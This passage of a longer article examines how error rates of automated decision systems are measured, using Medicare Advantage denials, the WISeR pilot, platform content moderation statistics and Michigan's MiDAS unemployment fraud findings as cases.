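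The 13% figure also has limits. It comes from 247 cases, so the margin of error is around 4 points either way. Some of the denials relied on insurers' internal criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and official guidance at the time did not make clear whether insurers could use such criteria. A 2023 federal rule has since barred them from being stricter than traditional Medicare. The inspectors also found that insurers had rejected some requests for lack of documents when the records on file were sufficient, which weakens the paperwork explanation for reversals.

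An audit like this could compare software with people, which appeal statistics cannot do because published counts do not separate denials that began with an algorithm from those that began with a human reviewer. An insurer could sample both kinds for blind review, as Utah could with prescription renewals. It should also sample approvals, because appeals do not reveal false negatives (wrongly approved claims).

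### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute over automated denials concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's plans and the estates of deceased members filed a proposed class action in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. According to the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that the defendants used an AI program to deny coverage in breach of their insurance agreements.

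Their complaint alleged that the tool had an error rate of 90%. This was a reversal rate, the share of appealed denials that patients eventually got overturned. The complaint also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right and apply to the same denials, between 0.18% and 99.98% of the denials were wrong. UnitedHealth has answered that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

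No court had ruled on the tool's accuracy by August 2026. The claims now depend on the narrower question of whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs' cases. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' judgment (Albarazi, 2026, *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*). The plaintiffs' experts had until 14 September to file declarations supporting a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their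 insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

Newer federal figures look bad for naviHealth, but they suggest that other companies' first decisions have problems too. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for nursing facility admission in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. When people appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97% of them. If people appealed other denials equally often, the figures imply that insurers also overturned about 92% of the other denials that were appealed.

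The admission figures also leave out much of what the tool does. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by the care provider association LeadingAge, notes that they exclude requests to continue a stay, and that facilities submit an average of two to four of these per patient. The inspectors plan to review a sample of case files, which could show how many of the original denials were wrong.

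### Software that may approve but not refuse

Some lawmakers have responded by restricting who may deny care. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI to review requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Federal law overrides most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage, so the California law mainly protects people with other coverage. Utah's prescription pilot also sets stricter rules for refusals than for approvals.

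A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. Software that can only approve coverage can still save time, and Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, accept that faster reviews could get patients care sooner.

The rule's protection depends on what the clinician does. Suppose 80 of 1,000 requests fail the coverage rules. The software approves 850, including 10 that should fail, and sends the other 150 to a clinician, including 70 that should fail. A clinician who refuses all 150 will wrongly deny the 80 that meet the rules, and the insurer can still show that a clinician signed each denial. The clinician also has reason to expect invalid requests, because nearly half of those in the queue should fail, compared with 8% of all requests.

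There is little evidence yet on whether SB 1120 has reduced wrongful denials. Insurers could test the clinicians' review by slipping some requests that the software would have approved into their queue. If clinicians denied many of these requests, being in the queue would be influencing their decisions.

### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare is now testing the same safeguard. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot will run until the end of 2031. Private companies, mostly technology firms, review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, and may use AI to do so. CMS's *WISeR Model RFA*, the programme's founding document, justifies it with an estimate that waste accounts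 for 25% of health spending.

Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial. But the contractors earn a percentage of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, so they profit from denials. CMS has two checks on this incentive. A contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce its pay, but only by 5–10%, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit.

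Appeals are a weak check on denials. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, and so risks not being paid. If appeals and reversals are as common as they were in traditional Medicare in 2022, contractors will lose their payment on 1.8% of denials and would keep it on the rest even if every denial were wrong.

EFF's records show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Automatic approval defeats the purpose of the review, but a rule that restricts only refusals does not prevent it.

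The best evidence of WISeR's effect is a *JAMA* study described in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and other targeted services by about 20% in the first six months, while services that CMS had dropped from the plan did not change significantly. The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

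The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may never have reached a reviewer, because doctors can respond to prior authorization by not requesting the care. Even a perfect audit of denials would miss those patients, since they are not counted in denials or appeals.

The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal of WISeR, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding it. A temporary spending law keeps the programme running until 11 December 2026, when Congress will have to decide again.

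### Care that arrives too late

A successful appeal removes a denial from the insurer's list of refusals, but the patient has still lost time. Appeals over nursing facility admissions took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. Many patients wait in hospital, where they may owe a daily charge, and lose days of rehabilitation. Others go home without the care or pay for it themselves, and a later approval may be useless to them.

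The harm that remains after correction can therefore be large even when nearly every appeal succeeds. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies coverage to 100 patients, of whom 25 appeal and 24 win. If approval comes too late to help six of those 24, appeals have helped only 18 of the 100 patients, even though the reversal rate is 96%.

Delays can also harm patients whose requests are never denied. WISeR contractors are supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from the Office of Senator Cantwell gives average waits of 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals, where approval had previously taken one to three days. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for injections. The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start, and the letters from CMS do not show how individual patients fared. But an error table would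 count an approval as correct even if the patient had spent 20 days in pain waiting for it. To count this harm, an insurer or agency has to report how long patients waited as well as how many requests it denied. The Office of Representative DelBene (2026) asked CMS in June for both, broken down by state.

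## Rare violations and severe accusations in content moderation

Health insurers publish little about wrongful denials beyond the results of appeals. Large online platforms publish much more about the posts they remove, but few of their statistics count both wrongful removals and missed violations. Because most posts break no rule, even a very accurate filter can wrongly remove many posts, and some of those removals come with a serious accusation.

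In this section, a false positive is a post that the platform removed or an account that it banned even though no rule was broken, and a false negative is a post or account that broke a rule but stayed up.

### When violations are rare

Suppose people upload a billion posts, and a filter catches 99% of those that break the rules and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The table shows the filter's precision, the share of its removals that are correct, at three base rates.

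| Posts that break the rules | Violating posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900,000 | 990,000 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 990,000 | 999,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99,000 | 999,900 | 9% |

When 0.1% of posts break the rules, the filter removes slightly more innocent posts than violating ones. For nine in ten removals to be correct, it could flag at most 110,000 innocent posts, or about one in 9,000. A filter for something very rare, such as images of child abuse, has to flag an even smaller share of innocent posts.

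### What platforms count

| Statistic | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all views that go to violating content | Wrongful removals |
| Proactive rate | Share of the violating content acted on that the platform found before a user reported it | Wrongful removals and content nobody found |
| Precision | Share of removals that were correct | Violations left up |
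| Restored content | Removals that the platform reversed | Mistakes that nobody appealed or noticed |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of violating content that the system caught | Wrongful removals |

The proactive rate is the easiest to misread. A platform that removes 100 violating posts, 99 of them before anyone reports them, has a proactive rate of 99% whether it missed ten others or 10,000. The rate can also rise because users have given up on reporting. TikTok's rate was 99.1% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the same quarter, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, 87% of them automatically, and reinstated 8.4 million.

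Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first published its precision in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It said that about one removal in ten was wrong and that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the second looks far better because it divides them by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which were never at risk of removal. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts the number of these mistakes that quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

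Meta estimates precision by having people re-examine a sample of removed content, as *Precision* (2025) explains. Unlike appeals, the sample includes removals that users never contested. But the estimate covers most enforcement actions, not all, and it gives a deleted joke the same weight as a photo that led to someone losing their account.

Prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. Meta has attributed several changes in prevalence to new training for reviewers, and in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) it announced that AI tools would help with the measurement. If similar models decide what to remove and what counts as a violation, the statistic will miss any mistakes they share, just as Utah's agreement rate misses shared mistakes.

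### Error rates under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first results, for the second half of 2025.

The three statistics in the template can be checked against each other by using them to calculate what share of the tested content broke the rules. For each violating item, a system makes on average (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrongful removals. The share is the overall error rate, 1 − accuracy, divided by the sum of these two numbers. For TikTok that is 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%. The last column below gives the result for the other platforms, assuming that each one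 measured all three statistics on the same content.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
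| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads, so a set in which 96% of items break the rules can't represent everything people post. The set probably consists mostly of content TikTok had already acted on. Social Media Today quotes the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that TikTok's systems acted on without human review. If the total excludes violations nobody found, that figure measures how much of the work is automated but is little help in estimating how much the system misses.

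Facebook's 52% may be less misleading than the figures that look much better, because it seems to come from content in which violations are rare. YouTube's system apparently caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations, despite its 98.9% accuracy. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures cannot all come from one error table, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least 90%.

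Readers therefore can't use these reports to rank the platforms. The rules require separate figures for all 24 official EU languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram supplied them all.

### How far AI has replaced moderators

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators, such as Accenture's (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Language models have since taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and Meta wants them to handle nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Employees told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*,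 2026).

Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to switch to AI only where it had consistently outperformed existing methods. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. People still make the final decision on appeals against account bans and on reports to the police.

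By November, Meta was reporting that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Unlike most statistics that companies offer for automation, these compare the AI with the people it replaces, on both kinds of error. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals and every mistake of a given kind is equally bad, the AI does less harm regardless of how much worse one kind is than the other.

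However, both figures are averages, and staff say the systems do worse outside English and often miss nuance. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also reports that Meta told staff to switch the underlying model from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Results for one model may not hold for the other. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so they could repeat those reviewers' mistakes.

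TikTok has given weaker reasons. In a 2024 email to British staff, obtained by the investigative newsroom TBIJ (2024), the company justified planned redundancies by citing "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability". That year it dismissed all 300 of its moderators in the Netherlands, then announced that it would replace about 500 more people elsewhere (Briefly's *Hundreds of TikTok UK moderator jobs at risk*). In 2025 it planned to replace its 150-person Berlin team with AI and contractors (The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*, 2025).

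According to Vox Markets, TikTok defended further cuts in Britain by saying that automation identified over 85% of the content the company removed, and that it took down 99% of problematic material before users reported it. Neither figure measures how often content was wrongly removed or compares automation with human moderators.

Official data do not show clearly how automated moderation is on the other platforms. X reported that people made nearly all its decisions, but Trujillo and colleagues found that many were almost instantaneous. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their summary reports but labelled no individual decision as fully automated.

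### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

Meta had already reduced its wrongful removals by removing less content. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme, loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped searching automatically for less serious violations, which it now acts on mainly when users report them.

In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. By the next quarter the reduction was more than 75% (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)). But eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals had also fallen, by as much as 50% in some categories. A platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision makes half as many wrongful removals, even though its judgments are no more accurate. Meta had not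 yet published its precision, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came simply from removing fewer posts.

Later figures suggest some progress. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by mid-2026, and precision on Facebook was about 91%.

Missed violations are harder to judge. Meta reported that prevalence was largely unchanged, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes two exceptions on Facebook. One is violent and graphic content, which roughly tripled from 0.06–0.07% of views in late 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events and an earlier one to changes in labelling, so the new policy may explain only part of the increase, or none of it.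 For hateful conduct, stable prevalence is only weakly reassuring, because posts that the looser rules permit no longer count as violations.

Meta reports wrongful removals in posts but missed violations in views, so nobody can calculate a break-even cost ratio from the two figures. Meta could fix this by estimating how many violating posts it leaves up, or how many views the wrongly removed posts would have had.

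### Tests against human moderators

Outside tests give less support to replacement than Meta's own, but they used old models, and models have improved greatly since. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Adi Levi and colleagues compared language models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos that advertisers might want to avoid. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, the reviewers scored 0.98 and the best model scored 0.91, at a small fraction of the cost. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells this kind of screening.

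Test sets also tend to overstate how well filters work, because they contain far more violations than ordinary traffic. For *HateDay* (2025), Manuel Tonneau and colleagues labelled 240,000 tweets sampled from a single day on Twitter, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Publicly available hate speech detectors did much worse on these tweets than on the usual academic test sets, and performed especially poorly in non-European languages.

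Dialect can matter as much as language. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The models learned this bias from labels that people had assigned. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. A moderator who has that information could therefore do better than either the model or a moderator who doesn't.

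Human moderation also has language gaps. The consultancy BSR, which Meta commissioned to examine its conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, concluded that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. One possible reason was that Arabic posts had not reached reviewers who understood the dialect. Meta's new systems could do better, since they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. But covering a language does not ensure accuracy in it, and an overall gain of 13% could hide a loss in Arabic or Swahili.

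### False accusations of child abuse

Averages also hide how much more serious some labels are than others. In February 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child abuse. Google disabled his account and reported him, as Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in 2022. He lost his email, his family photos and his phone number, and the police obtained a warrant for everything in the account.

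The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Two possible safeguards had therefore failed. Google has people review such images before it reports them, but they did not catch the software's mistake, and the company did not accept the correction once the police had cleared him.

The software's successes are hard to separate from mistakes like this one. Most detection matches uploads against known illegal images and is rarely wrong, but Google's classifier also flags uncatalogued ones, so it can find a child who is being abused now. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, said it alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims in 2021. According to Hill, that number included the San Francisco father's son.

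In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC, and over 27,000 signed a petition about wrongful bans and the lack of human help. Three users got their accounts back after the BBC raised their cases with Meta's press office. Meta acknowledged a fault affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the bans were wrong, and no one could work it out from a single global precision figure.

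Wrongly banning someone for child exploitation does much more harm than wrongly removing a post as spam. The banned person may lose a business or years of messages, and may have to explain the accusation to the police or an employer. Someone whose post is removed as spam loses some readers for a day or two, and few people would think worse of them. Other mistaken penalties can be similarly mild. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes how TikTok penalised the charity for a video meant to expose misinformation, and the charity had to complete a quiz before the penalty was lifted.

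Suppose human moderators make 1,000 wrongful removals, ten of which involve a false accusation of child exploitation. An AI system makes only 870, 13% fewer, but 20 of them involve such an accusation. The AI therefore makes 140 fewer ordinary mistakes and ten more false accusations of child exploitation. It does more harm overall if one such accusation is more than 14 times as bad as an ordinary wrongful removal, and few people would put the ratio at 14 or lower.

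At a large scale, even a low error rate can harm many people. Meta's platforms sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. If one in 1,000 concerned an innocent person, that would be more than 2,600 people in three months. Central systems can also fail everywhere at once, while human moderators often make mistakes but rarely all start making the same one at the same time. A bug that quarter briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives.

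### Missed abuse and injured moderators

A missed image of child abuse can do more harm than most wrongful bans. Strangers may keep copying it for years, and if it is new, the child may still be living with the abuser. A platform that raised its threshold for flagging images until false accusations almost disappeared would leave more of these children unprotected.

Part of the conflict comes from attaching several consequences to a single flag. Under the earlier formula, r ÷ (1 + r), each consequence can have its own threshold. If needlessly hiding an image for a day is a tenth as bad as leaving up a real abuse image, a platform should hide it at a probability of about 9%. If a wrongful permanent ban is nine times as bad as delaying a justified one, the platform should wait until the probability reaches 90% before banning the user. Platforms have less freedom over reporting, since American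 law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material once they know of it.

Automation also spares people from viewing the material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In a Kenyan lawsuit against Meta and a contractor, a doctor diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. People who sue are not a random sample, but the injuries are serious, and error statistics do not include them. TikTok says it uses AI partly to reduce moderators' exposure to distressing content, according to The Express Tribune.

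This is a good reason to automate the worst categories even if the machine is no more accurate than people. But people wrongly flagged in those categories face the most serious accusations, so a second review also matters most there. Meta plans to keep its experts for the most sensitive decisions, which would expose fewer people to the material but might give each of them a more disturbing queue. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) adds that many of the people who helped train these systems, and often suffered for it, now seem likely to lose their jobs.

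### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The DSA lets users in the EU complain to the platform for free and then go to an independent dispute body. Both routes also cover decisions to leave reported content up, so unlike insurance appeals, they can correct false negatives. In the law's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

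Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles reports for the second half of 2025 from platforms that include online shops as well as social media.

| | Decided | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court disputes | 7,770 | 85.5% |

Maynard calls the internal reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate, but it has the same weakness as insurers' reversal rates, because people choose which decisions to appeal. The rate varies widely, from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. YouTube's users have a reason not to appeal, since the company issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months.

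Reversals are more useful as a check on a platform's other claims. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, equal to 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative to enforce its rules. Its stated precision implies that only 2.4% of automated decisions were wrong, yet it received one complaint for every 17 actions. The precision figure looks too high unless nearly everyone with a grievance complained, though the 2.8% and 2.4% don't strictly contradict each other, because some complaints concerned human decisions or content that TikTok had left up.

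The out-of-court figure rests on very few cases. Users submitted about one dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. In an earlier official count, which covered only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of closed cases. Their rulings are not binding, and Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, accused platforms of often stonewalling when asked to correct mistakes. If a body rules for the user whenever a platform sends no evidence, part of the 85.5% reflects missing evidence rather than bad moderation.

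Fewer successful appeals could mean that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that fewer people can get them corrected. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram do not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta's staff say that getting a nuanced case to someone who can help has become much harder since the cuts (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

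## Michigan's automated fraud findings

A state agency that wrongly accuses someone can take their money, not just close their account as a platform can. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. In many cases, no employee made the decision. The agency later reviewed the findings and reversed most of them.

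MiDAS matched records and followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). The case is still relevant to replacing human judgment because the software was used to decide cases that staff had decided before. The failures came from what the agency accepted as proof, what it told people and how soon it collected money, and an agency could repeat all of them even with a far better model.

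A finding of fraud requires that the person deliberately misled the agency. In this section, a false positive is a fraud finding against someone who did not do so, even if the agency overpaid them. A false negative is fraud that the agency missed.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with what employers reported. Some mismatches came from the agency's arithmetic. If neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable weekly figures, the agency spread earnings evenly over a longer period. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Spreading the wages gives $500 for every week, so all eight honest claims look false. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed her wages as $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. Government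 Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another cause, a data import fault that left the system without all the information it needed.

After a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic contact had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14. The form mentioned a "question of eligibility" but did not explain the suspicion. One question, quoted in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information. Some multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional, because the software could not assess intent.

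If a person did not reply in time, the rules treated them as having knowingly misled the agency. An earlier version of the form had warned of this, but the new one warned only that the agency would decide based on the information it had. MiDAS then issued a notice of the overpayment, a notice of fraud that gave no reasons, and a bill for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment with interest. If they did not pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

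Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later because she had not answered. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

### What silence can prove

A missing reply is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are less likely to reply than innocent ones. In terms of odds,

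odds of fraud among people who don't reply = odds among everyone flagged × (share of guilty people who don't reply ÷ share of innocent people who don't reply).

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 flagged people committed fraud. If 60% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent ignore the questionnaire, 90 of the 600 people who don't reply are guilty. That is 15%, the same share as among everyone flagged. For even half of the people who don't reply to be guilty, guilty people would have to be 850 ÷ 150, or about 5.7, times as likely as innocent people not to reply.

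Innocent people had ordinary reasons for not responding. Some had moved, and others no longer checked the account they had opened to claim benefits. Neglecting an email in 2014 is therefore very weak evidence that a person lied on a claim in 2013. The agency could fairly say of some claimants that they had agreed to read its messages and keep their addresses current. For example, someone opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted deleting some notifications.

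An agency needs some rule for people who never answer its letters, or they could keep an overpayment by not replying. Michigan treated a single missing reply as enough to establish both the overpayment and fraud. An agency could instead recover the overpaid benefits by default if the wage records were good enough, but still require evidence of intent before it added a penalty and called the case fraud.

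### Two reviews and their denominators

The best-known figure, 93%, comes from a first review in 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. The agency re-examined 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor, and 20,965 of those turned out not to be fraud. A federal appeals court later attributed the 93% figure to the state's Auditor General, but the plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that they had taken it from news articles.

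The second review was more complete. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers all 62,784 unappealed findings from the period. It separates findings the software made alone from those it passed to an investigator. The counts of reversed and upheld findings below are calculated from the agency's percentages.

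| | Findings | Reversed | Upheld | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40,195 | 34,200 (85%) | 6,000 | 0.18 |
| Passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 9,900 (44%) | 12,700 | 1.3 |
| All unappealed findings | 62,784 | 44,100 (70%) | 18,700 | 0.42 |

The last column compares the automated findings with making no findings, which would have avoided every false accusation but missed every fraud that the review upheld. The automated findings did less harm only if a false accusation is less than 18% as bad as a missed fraud. That weighting is hard to defend, because the agency could still have recovered overpaid benefits without alleging fraud.

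The 93% figure covers the cases the agency examined first. If those cases were all among the 40,195 automated findings in the second review, about 74% of the remaining automated findings were wrong. The 85% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the software's fraud findings were wrong when it worked alone.

These percentages also count a fraud finding as wrong if the person was overpaid but did not intend fraud. According to the agency, this was true of most of the people it cleared. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at spotting overpayments than the percentages suggest. Its worst errors were in applying the more severe label, fraud, which also carried the penalty.

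The agency was reviewing its own work after a scandal, and some reversals may mean that it lacked proof of intent, not that the person was innocent. But it should have had that proof before charging anyone a fourfold penalty.

### What the investigators added

The error rate was 85% for automated fraud findings and 44% for findings with human involvement. Human involvement may not explain the difference, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. The figures also cover only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so two groups of investigators could have the same 44% error rate but decide the other cases very differently.

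| Per 1,000 cases passed to investigators | Investigators screen well | Investigators approve everything |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fraud | 150 | 560 |
| No fraud | 850 | 440 |
| Fraud findings | 268 | 1,000 |
| Wrong findings | 118 (44%) | 440 (44%) |

In the middle column, investigators receive the same weak cases as the software and clear 732 innocent people, while in the last column they receive stronger cases and clear nobody. The number of cases investigators cleared would show which column is closer to the truth, but the review counted only the accusations they let stand.

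Court records give some reason to doubt the middle column. Staff who decided cases could apply the same rules as MiDAS, so they would reach the same result as the software when a claimant had not replied. Employees' names appear beside nearly every step in Michelle Davison's case, but the employees still found fraud after she failed to answer a questionnaire sent to an old address. She later won her appeal.

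It is sometimes unclear whether a person or the software made a finding. An agency witness attributed the findings against Kristen Mendyk to an examiner, but the log shows that the software closed each case within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

CSG, the consultancy that advised the agency, had proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that examiners review them. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with a recommendation but not to agree with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Under those conditions, human review might have stopped fewer errors than one would expect. An error rate of 44% is terrible for accusations of fraud, whatever the investigators contributed. But neither review measured the error rate of the staff who decided cases before MiDAS, so the two can't be compared.

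### Numbers that would have raised the alarm

The easiest way to detect the problem would have been to measure precision, the share of fraud findings that were correct, on a random sample. If 85% of findings are wrong, a check of 50 would usually put the wrong share within about 10 percentage points of that figure. Even a check of ten would find at least five wrong more than 99% of the time. Small samples can reveal very common errors like this one, although Utah's 250 prescription renewals are too few to rule out a rare error.

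Appeal results strongly suggested that many fraud findings were wrong, but they did not measure the error rate precisely. A state audit found that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of appealed fraud cases (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed*, 2016). They dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency, according to the Associated Press (2017). The backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015.

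People appealed only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud findings, or 7.3%, and judges did not uphold 92% of those appealed. Even if all the findings that judges did not uphold were wrong, the share of all findings that were wrong could have been anywhere from 7% to 99%, based on appeals alone. In Medicare Advantage, the reversal rate greatly overstated the share of denials that were wrong, but in Michigan, 70% of the unappealed findings were wrong too. Few appeals can mean that people accept a decision or that they have never heard of it, so the agency also needed to count returned letters and unopened notices.

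Time to correction is the time between a wrong decision and its reversal. The district court's opinion and the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) contain dates for four people whom the agency eventually cleared.

| | Finding | Before the reversal | Reversal | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Bauserman | December 2014 | Appealed on time; lost his tax refund in June 2015 | September 2015 | 10 months |
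| Teddy Broe | July 2014 | Lost his tax refunds in May 2015 | November 2015 | 16 months |
| Patti Jo Cahoo | May 2015 | Filed for bankruptcy in September 2016 | February 2017 | 20 months |
| Michelle Davison | January 2015 | Lost her 2015 federal tax refund | May 2017 | 28 months |

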